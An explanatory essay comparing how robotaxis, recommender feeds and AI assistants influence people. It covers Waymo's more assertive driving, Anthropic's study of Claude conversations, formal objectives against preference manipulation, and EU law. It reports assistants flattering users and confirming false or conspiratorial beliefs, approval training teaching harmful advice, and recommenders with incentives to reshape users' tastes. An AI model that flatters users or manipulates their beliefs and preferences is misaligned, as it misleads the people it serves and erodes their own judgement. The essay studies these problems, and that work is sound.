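SFist (2025) reported in June that David Margines, Waymo's director of product management, had confirmed that its cars were driving more like people. He said this had made them safer, though SFist had not seen the data. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) quotes another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, who said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a parked delivery van will now cross a double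 yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

Neither manager gave bullying as the reason, but the change affects anyone who has learned to expect the cars to drive timidly. Bindley spoke to a pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, who was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he passed in front of it. A passenger, Jennifer Jeffries, was pleased that the cars could now handle driving downtown.

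Margines told reporters that his team had expected a trade-off between obeying every law and getting passengers to their destinations in a reasonable time. According to Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco*, he said there wasn't one, because an assertive car is more predictable and does what people expect of other drivers. But a car that always gives way is also predictable, which is why Rojas can go first. Margines seems to mean that people can predict a Waymo better if they can treat it like any other car, without learning separate habits for it.

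That may be true once people have adjusted, but a software update can change a fleet much faster than people change their habits. The invented commuter, for example, blocks automated cars because she has learned that they back off. If an update made them back off only as often as human drivers do, blocking would be worse for her than easing off. Her goals would be the same and her belief about the cars would have been correct until then, but she might find out about the update only through a near miss.

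In 2026, people still disagreed about what to expect from Waymo's cars. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) includes complaints about cars that freeze at minor obstacles and cause traffic jams, and others about cars that push ahead. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo that tried to get past police cars holding back freeway traffic, until officers blocked it with their cruisers. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that California regulators then banned the cars from the state's freeways after several incidents. Neither writer connects the incidents to the change in driving style.

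### Beliefs and judgements in assistant logs

People who talk to an assistant often type out what they believe and what they plan to do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were working at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. A small model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk:

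| What could happen | Rated severe | Number rated moderate or severe | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user comes to believe something false | 0.076% | 7,200 | 0.048% |
| The user hands moral judgements to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 7,883 | None found |
| The user hands over actions or decisions that depend on personal values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 13,172 | 0.018% |

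Sharma and colleagues call the first two columns of figures "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely reveals what a person values or does next. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. Whether this harms the patient depends on how the doctor behaves.

The averages are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% in conversations about health.

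The percentages also make the ratings look more exact than they are. The model's rating was within one level of the human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counts as agreeing with a "severe" one. Small errors matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, two thirds of the rate reported for false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

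### What users said afterwards

Some users had sent messages the assistant wrote for them, often to a partner or an ex, and came back to say they regretted it. They said the words had not sounded like their own, or they should have trusted their intuition. By contrast, most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and some thanked the assistant for opening their eyes.

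The people who regretted a message could still judge it by what they had wanted before, while those who had come to believe in a conspiracy saw nothing to regret, like Bob after his feed converted him. But Bob's preferences had changed, whereas a man who wrongly thinks his colleagues are spying on him may want only what he always wanted, to be left alone. Evidence that they are not spying could in principle lead him to object to what the assistant told him.

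Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential, and those in which users had adopted false beliefs, received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received a smaller share than average, but this is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify them.

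The high ratings fit Williams and colleagues' simulations, in which training on approval taught an assistant to give harmful advice. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the software that stands in for human ratings during training. When it chose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts, disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common. Users sometimes like these conversations, but that doesn't show that training on modern preference models makes them more frequent.

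### Change or selection

Most of the conversations that risked distorting beliefs did so because the assistant agreed with what the user already thought. It rarely made up false information. Most of these users asked for confirmation and then built on it, so the distortion tended to grow. A person who ended a conversation sure that someone was persecuting him had usually begun it with a suspicion. To measure what the assistant added, researchers would need to compare these users with similar people who had discussed the same suspicion with a friend, searched the web or kept it to themselves. Logs contain no such comparison group, so they don't provide an inaction baseline.

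They also contain only people who chose to use the assistant. Someone who wants to hear that her boyfriend is a narcissist may return to an assistant because it makes such judgments. Her later conversations will contain more of them, whether the assistant changed her mind or she picked it because it agreed with her.

Changes over time raise the same difficulty. In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued gradually for months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to any one cause. Different people may have begun leaving ratings, which could explain the rise.

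To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 900 people rate conversations about ordinary tasks, 2% of which have this potential, and 100 rate conversations about personal crises, 20% of which have it. The overall rate is 3.8%. If the assistant then makes fewer basic mistakes and half of the first group stop rating because they have less to complain about, the rate rises to 5.3%, although nobody's conversations have changed. Sharma and colleagues found that rates also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change of subject can't explain the whole rise, but the kind of people discussing those subjects may have changed too.

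Preferences are even harder to observe. The researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not know what any user valued beforehand. A user who writes that she trusts only the assistant's moral guidance may have lost confidence in her own judgement over several months, or she may always have deferred to someone else.

Selection affects the road recordings in another way. Few drivers choose to be near a Waymo, but they do choose whether to cut in front of it. If cautious drivers keep their distance, as they seemed to in 2023, and only bold ones cut in, the typical recorded gap will be shorter even if no one drives differently.

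### Scale, repetition and choice

| | Automated cars | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | 15 American cities; probably over 100 million miles by Waymos in the seven months to March 2026 | At least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems |
| **Repetition** | Many meetings of a few seconds with different cars from one fleet | Conversations that can run to hundreds of exchanges |
| **Whether the person chose to be involved** | Passengers did; other drivers and pedestrians did not | Users did; the people they ask about did not |

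Understanding AI estimated the mileage, and the number of users comes from Bengio and colleagues. At this scale, even rare problems affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day had the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs, though they expect rates to differ between companies.

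Rojas seldom meets the same car twice, but she talks about Waymos as a single type of driver and applies what she learns from one to all of them. She couldn't safely do that with human drivers, who vary. By contrast, someone who uses an assistant may deal with the same system every day and tell it a great deal about himself, which gives it more opportunity to affect him in particular. But neither the road recordings nor the logs track the same person from one encounter to the next.

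Most people affected by a robotaxi are not its customers. *Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of people's encounters with robots in public transport spaces, notes that earlier researchers repeatedly saw bystanders accommodate the machines by clearing a path or adjusting how they moved. A pedestrian who waits to see what a Waymo will do is giving up time for somebody else's journey.

Assistant users, by contrast, often ask to be influenced. In conversations where people risked handing over their moral judgement, nearly all explicitly asked for a verdict. Their consent makes the influence easier to defend, but it counts for less when someone has nowhere else to turn. In conversations with moderate or severe signs of dependence on the assistant, about a quarter of users had lost or rejected other sources of support.

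## Which remedies carry over between driving, feeds and assistants

Engineers have proposed several ways of limiting influence, usually for one setting. Most depend on conditions in that setting, such as a driver's preferences staying the same during a merge, or a user being able to answer a question before the influence starts.

### Charging the car for the trouble it causes

The 2016 driving planner loses nothing by making a driver brake unless her braking also lowers the car's own score. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, put a price on her inconvenience. They work with costs, which are reward functions with the sign reversed, so lower is better:

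$$C_R = C_R^{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\ C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

$C_R^{\text{self}}$ is the car's own cost, and $C_H$ is the driver's cost after her best response to the car's plan. $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is her cost in a comparison case, and $\lambda_c$ is a weight the designers choose. Suppose merging now saves the car 3 seconds and delays her by 2. The car merges if the weight is 1 and waits if it is 2. The penalty never falls below zero, so the car gains nothing by leaving her better off than in the comparison case. Sun and colleagues justify this with psychological research in which people give losses more weight than gains.

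The result depends heavily on the comparison case. The cases tried were a road without the automated car, a car whose only aim is to help the driver, and a car that carries on as it was. In one simulation, the driver wants to turn right at a junction while the automated car comes straight on from her left. Without the car, or with a perfectly helpful one, she would turn at once, so the planner incurs a penalty for delaying her and the automated car gives way. If the comparison is a car that holds its speed, she would have had to slow down anyway, so there is no penalty and the automated car goes first. Traffic rules can settle which comparison is fair. On a main road, the car going straight usually has priority, but at an unmarked junction in much of Europe, the vehicle coming from the right does, which here is the driver's.

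Comparing the car with its own previous course has another weakness. The simulated planner recalculates every tenth of a second, so once the car has begun to drift across the line, the drift becomes the baseline and finishing the cut-in adds no penalty. A feed that used last week's feed as its baseline would have the same flaw.

Courtesy to one person can also disadvantage someone else. In a simulation with a high weight on courtesy, the automated car backs up to block a third vehicle until the favoured driver has passed. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that being courteous to everyone on a busy road is harder, and that they have no good way to set the weight.

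They found some evidence that people drive this way. They took 153 lane changes from recordings of a Californian highway, fitted cost functions to 100 of them and tested the result on the other 53. Adding the courtesy term brought the simulated paths closer to the real ones. But a driver who leaves room behind him may be trying to avoid being hit, and the model's simple measure of distance may not fully capture that motive. Later planners estimate how considerate each driver is. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) infer this from the driver's movements, using the same social value orientation that Shirado and colleagues calculated. The car estimates that orientation but does not plan for the possibility that its own actions might change it.

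The courtesy charge has to be measured by somebody's reward function. This is easy for a single merge, because the driver's reward function is the same before and after, but Bob's changes when his feed pushes him. Suppose the feed earns the score Bob gives each step at the time, minus a courtesy charge, with a weight of 1, for leaving him worse off than if it had done nothing. The charge for the first push is 110 points, because natural Bob gives it −100 when he could have had +10. After that he is a conspiracy theorist who prefers being pushed, so the charge is zero. With the charge, pushing overtakes doing nothing in total score at the fourth step instead of the third. The weight would have to be about 297 to prevent this for 365 steps.

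If natural Bob judged every step, each push would incur a 110-point penalty and never be worthwhile. But the designers would have to decide that his opinion outranks the converted Bob's, and the same decision would penalize Diana's trainer for every nudge off the sofa. Driving has this problem too if the planner deals with the same commuter for months. Measured by her preferences at the time, the penalty for cutting in ahead of her falls from 2 points a morning to 1, then to half a point, and finally to zero once she enjoys blocking the car.

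### Penalties for moving people off course

A courtesy cost penalizes harm measured by a person's standards, whereas a penalty for departing from an inaction baseline penalizes changing those standards. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues scored their recommenders by three sets of tastes. They describe the mixture as a hedge, since nobody knows how heavily to penalize a change of taste, but the right penalty is unlikely to be zero. They also warn that a system scored by starting tastes alone would try to keep people as they were. That would be bad for Giang, who wants to value seriousness less.

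A stricter version replaces the penalty with a rule that the system may raise the user's score only through policies under which his preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system. Carroll and colleagues applied this rule to their small examples in 2024 and found that the only policy it allowed was usually to do nothing.

One of those examples involves a physical robot. A person and a robot work in a video game kitchen, where she can carry onions to the pots or deliver finished soups. Doing either task makes her like it more. If $\theta$ is her taste for carrying onions, from 0 to 1, each onion she carries moves it halfway from its current value to 1, so a person who starts at 0 reaches 0.875 after three onions. Every soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so someone who likes carrying onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises her enjoyment at each moment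 therefore has a reason to block the plates until she gives up and carries onions. A robot built to serve her starting taste for delivering soups has a reason to stop her from ever trying an onion.

The example is imaginary, but it shows that a machine can change someone's tastes by getting in their way, as a car can. A penalty for changing her tastes would discourage both robots from obstructing her if it compared her tastes with those she would have in a kitchen where she could move freely. It would not discourage a robot from blocking her all day without changing her tastes.

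For the same reason, the penalty does very little when engineers apply it to a single merge. The other driver's preferences don't change, so the planner incurs no penalty, even when it singles out learners. If the penalty also covered her movements, the car could hardly drive. For example, if 1,800 evenly spaced cars pass each hour, one passes every 2 seconds, so a car that needs a 3-second gap to join without making anyone slow down can never merge. Dragan's cars that could not merge had the same problem.

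A penalty on lasting changes in drivers' habits makes more sense. An operator could compare following distances and turn-taking in cities with robotaxis and in similar cities without them, and penalize the whole fleet if the difference grows. Feeds have no baseline this good, since every feed has to show something. The comparison would also catch unplanned effects, such as players learning to ignore the cautious car's right of way in Cooper and colleagues' study.

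### Planning less far ahead

Bob's feed converts him only if it optimizes over at least three steps, so a simple remedy might be to have it optimize over fewer. Carroll and colleagues found that this removes some incentives to influence people, leaves others and can create new ones.

A short planning horizon prevents slow influence, because a system can't learn a ten-step method of persuasion if it is scored on only five steps. It also makes influence less worthwhile when it requires giving up some score early. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a model with two possible reward functions, in which the person can change once and never back. If the best long-run average score after the change exceeds the best one without it, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy brings the change about. The theorem uses the scores people give at each moment, so it is open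 to the same doubts about adding up scores from a person's different selves.

Clickbait earns a click immediately with a misleading headline and disappoints the user later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will keep choosing it, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon will account for the trust that users lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tested longer horizons for this reason, and they worked. But a longer horizon may also let the system learn how to make people compulsive viewers.

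The paper's appendix gives an example in which the incentive to influence the person appears and then disappears. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Leaving the person alone earns 1 point a step.

| Steps the system counts | Total if it influences the person | Total if it leaves the person alone |
|---|---|---|
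| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

An engineer who tested this system only at 5 and 20 steps would wrongly conclude that it never has an incentive to influence people, because it has one from 6 to 15 steps.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Each retraining of this seemingly one-step system uses data produced by the previous version, so the predictions come to reflect the system's own later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining ends at the same policy as planning for the whole session. They add that real platforms are messier, with filters, re-ranking and changing users. Assistants have a similar ambiguity. An assistant trained on approval of single replies arguably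 has the shortest possible horizon, yet it learns to flatter because flattery pleases users straight away.

Shortening the planning horizon hardly helps with a car, because the other driver brakes so soon. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, the planner looked only one second ahead, in ten equal steps, and the selfish version still cut in and made the driver brake. An even shorter horizon would be dangerous, because a car travelling at 108 kilometres an hour needs nearly 4 seconds to stop, even when braking hard at 8 metres per second squared.

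A longer planning horizon may help more on the road, as it did with clickbait. A planner that predicts drivers' refusals to yield, like those of Sagheb and colleagues' simulated driver, has an incentive to merge less, but also to shape drivers' habits for its own benefit.

### Rewards that leave out one path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose changing which consequences count toward the reward while keeping the horizon the same. Designers mark part of the world as delicate, such as a user's tastes, then train the system on the reward it would have earned if that part had followed its default course. A recommender trained this way is rewarded for finding a video the user already likes, but not for making him like videos that are easier to supply, because the calculation leaves out any effect its choices have on later clicks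 by changing his tastes.

A penalty gives the system a reason to keep tastes near a baseline, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no reason to change or protect them. The system may still change them by accident. Carroll and colleagues observe that the approach relies on accidental changes being milder than those the system has a reason to cause, and that this looks doubtful in Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender. The system also can't take account of harm that occurs through the path it ignores. If the designers have marked a user's mood as delicate and a month of grim news makes him miserable, the system won't count his misery as a harm.

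The causal path to cut is fairly clear for a feed but not for a car. If designers mark the driver's immediate reaction as delicate, the planner has to assume that she will do what she would have done anyway, at the same speed and in the same lane. The planner then treats her as a moving obstacle again, and the car goes back to waiting at the on-ramp. This removes the planner's incentive to bluff, but also its ability to predict that an ordinary driver will ease off when someone signals and takes their turn.

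A narrower remedy would let the planner count on the driver braking now but ignore any benefit from her being more submissive next month. In Sagheb and colleagues' terms, it would use her present response but assume that her strategy $z$, and the rule $\phi$ by which it changes, develop as they would have without the car. A fleet trained this way would have no incentive to build a reputation for aggression. But it would also ignore the loss from teaching drivers to resist, which is its only self-interested reason to merge less often. No experiment in the driving research described here has tested such a planner.

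### A veto for every possible self

In the remedies so far, the designers choose one standard, such as the person's starting tastes. Carroll and colleagues also propose a test that gives every standard a vote. A policy $\pi$ passes if each reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as the system's absence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

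This test is called unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy can improve on for one of the person's selves without being worse for another. The combined rule is called ParetoUD.

A rule that gives every version of a person a veto still permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would rather be a cook, and the teacher would rather be a teacher, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore push Taylor either way. The rule also protects Bob, because Bob as he would be without influence vetoes every push. But it gives Diana a veto when she is tired, so her trainer has to leave her on the sofa.

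On the road, the test blocks almost everything. Suppose a driver loses 2 seconds when the car merges and nothing when it stays away. Her only reward function gives −2 to merging and 0 to staying away, so the merge fails. A polite merge, with a signal and a wide gap, might delay her by only half a second, but it fails too. Under this rule, nobody could pull out of a side street if it delayed another driver at all. The veto makes sense for a feed, which is supposed to serve its user, but traffic works only because people accept small losses for the sake of strangers.

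Engineers could keep the test by changing its baseline or its scope. If the alternative to an automated car is a human driver who would have taken the same gap and delayed another driver by 2 seconds, a merge that delays her by 1 second passes. Or the test could cover a year instead of a moment. If the fleet delays her by 2 seconds on 250 mornings and saves her 3 seconds by letting her in on 250 evenings, she is 250 seconds better off. Drivers who meet the fleet only in the mornings would still be right to object.

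Kanwal and Tran also find the test too conservative, and expect it to recommend inaction in most real cases. They propose limits with some tolerance built in. One, which they call reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied a person may be with the whole history, judged by her final preferences. This limit alone would let Bob's feed convert him, because he would be delighted with the history afterward, so Kanwal and Tran combine it with others, including one on manipulation. They did not apply the limit to driving, but it is more reliable there because a merge doesn't change the driver's preferences. A tolerance of a second or so would allow the polite merge and rule out the rude one. The car would still have to estimate the driver's dissatisfaction, because it can't ask her.

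### Eight objectives compared

ParetoUD is one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared. They differ in whose scores count when a person's reward function can change. The table applies them to Bob and Diana, whose cases are mathematically identical, and to Derek, a character adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His assistant can push him into becoming one, but he will then be unhappy and dislike that life.

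| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Influenced, if the system counts three steps or more | Left alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influenced | Pushed into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
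| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Left alone | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Left alone | Pushed into poetry |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self's, each with a veto | Left alone | Left alone |

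No row both leaves Bob alone and gets Diana off the sofa. The privileged reward comes closest, but only if the designers choose a different self in each case, which means making the moral judgement themselves. The poetry column shows that serving a person's starting wishes can change those wishes. Derek loses 10 points at every step by the scores he would give as a poet.

Maximizing real-time reward, the objective closest to what engagement-driven feeds pursue, can even favor influence that every one of a person's selves would rather avoid. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the influence, they score being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. They prefer being left alone by 5 points both before and after, but over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 points, while influencing them twice and then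 stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

During a single merge, the other driver's reward function stays the same, and it is the one she would have had without the car. If it is also the only one designers can privilege, seven of the eight objectives lead to the same policy. Only the myopic objective can differ, because it ignores everything after the next step. Under those seven, the car does whatever suits the other driver best, because none of them includes a term for the passenger's own goal of getting somewhere. The courtesy cost does include one, $C_R^{\text{self}}$, which makes it more useful for traffic than any of the eight.

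### Telling people and asking them

A feed platform doesn't have to infer everything about its users from their clicks, because it can tell them what it is optimising, give them controls and ask which changes they would welcome. Kanwal and Tran separate what an algorithm chooses from the design that people decide, such as how an app frames its options and when it asks for input. Disclosure and controls belong to that design, so they don't depend on a correct model of the user.

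Bob can protect himself if the platform asks whether he wants to become more interested in conspiracy theories before it shows him any, but asking afterwards is too late. An assistant can do better than a feed because it can keep a person's reasons as well as her choice. When Alice asks for fast food after months of healthy eating, it could show her what she wrote about her health and let her weigh that against what she wants now. This doesn't settle whether her earlier or current preference should take priority.

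Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. A platform that profits from one answer can pick the form of question that tends to produce it.

A switch also can't undo what happened before someone used it. In the trial at X, leaving the algorithmic feed barely changed people's opinions, perhaps because they still followed accounts it had shown them. A more useful control would let users see which accounts they had followed on the algorithm's suggestion and unfollow them all at once.

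A driver can't set preferences in the planning software of a stranger's car as it passes her at 100 kilometres an hour, and the merge would be over before anyone could ask her. The car can tell her a little, through its indicators or a label that says no one is driving. But disclosure changes how people respond to the car. Riley Rojas goes first at stop signs because she can tell that the other car is a Waymo. The robots that kept their influence in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments were also harder to anticipate, so other drivers might go ahead of a car that honestly announced its intentions.

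The public can still use licensing and traffic law to decide in advance how strangers' cars should interact, much as one person uses a settings page to decide how an app should behave. A driver has some say in those rules as a voter, and she can learn them before she sets out.

### What European law looks at

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI, including systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or the effect of "materially distorting the behaviour of a person". The distortion must come from "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

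The ban does not depend on whether the person's preferences changed. Bob's conversion would matter only for what it led him to do, and an assistant that tricked someone into one ruinous payment could break the law without changing her preferences. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 draw on EU consumer law to interpret material distortion. They count psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm, and leave lawful persuasion outside the ban. The Act's approach is therefore similar to that of the philosophers who ask how a decision came about, and it takes no position on whether changing preferences is worse than steering actions.

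On this wording, an ordinary merge is plainly legal, because the driver sees the car and makes a sensible decision about it. The car at the crossroads in He and colleagues' simulation might count as deceptive, because it gets the driver to yield by seeming to go ahead. The planner that drifts towards a driver to find out whether she is paying attention might too. But losing a second is not significant harm. The ban would become relevant only if such manoeuvres made crashes reasonably likely, and a regulator would then have simpler grounds for taking the car off the road.

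Another ban in Article 5 covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A planner that had learned to cut in ahead of elderly drivers might fall under it if people got hurt. Inexperience is not on the list, so learner drivers would be covered only on the basis of their age.

The Article 5 ban also may not cover driving planners. Under Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, only a few provisions, not including Article 5, apply to high-risk AI in products covered by certain older EU laws, such as the type-approval rules for motor vehicles. A driving planner is probably a safety component of an approved vehicle, and if so, a literal reading exempts it from the ban. A lawyer could reply that a system that breaks Article 5 is prohibited, not high-risk, so the exception doesn't apply.

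The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic defines the duty to give way without referring to what other drivers want. A driver must not continue if that might compel others to "change the direction or speed of their vehicles abruptly". The word "abruptly" works much like the courtesy cost, since it allows a driver to make someone ease off but not brake hard. An engineer can check this with a speed sensor, and the rule applies equally to commuters who hate being cut up and those who have come to enjoy the contest. It is cruder than a courtesy cost because it does not penalize a delay that is long but gentle.

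The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems mainly through disclosure and user choice. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, and any options for changing them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version that does not rely on profiling the user. This version is a user control and has the same limits as other user controls. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the risks their systems pose, including to public debate, elections and people's mental well-being, and take steps to reduce them.

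The risk assessment is closer to a penalty for departing from a baseline, because it makes a company look for population-wide effects that no single user could notice. But the law sets no baseline, so a platform can report on polarisation without estimating what its users would otherwise have thought. Robotaxi fleets fall outside these duties. The Convention's duty to give way applies to one manoeuvre at a time, so a fleet could obey it at every junction while the drivers around it gradually stopped taking turns to go.
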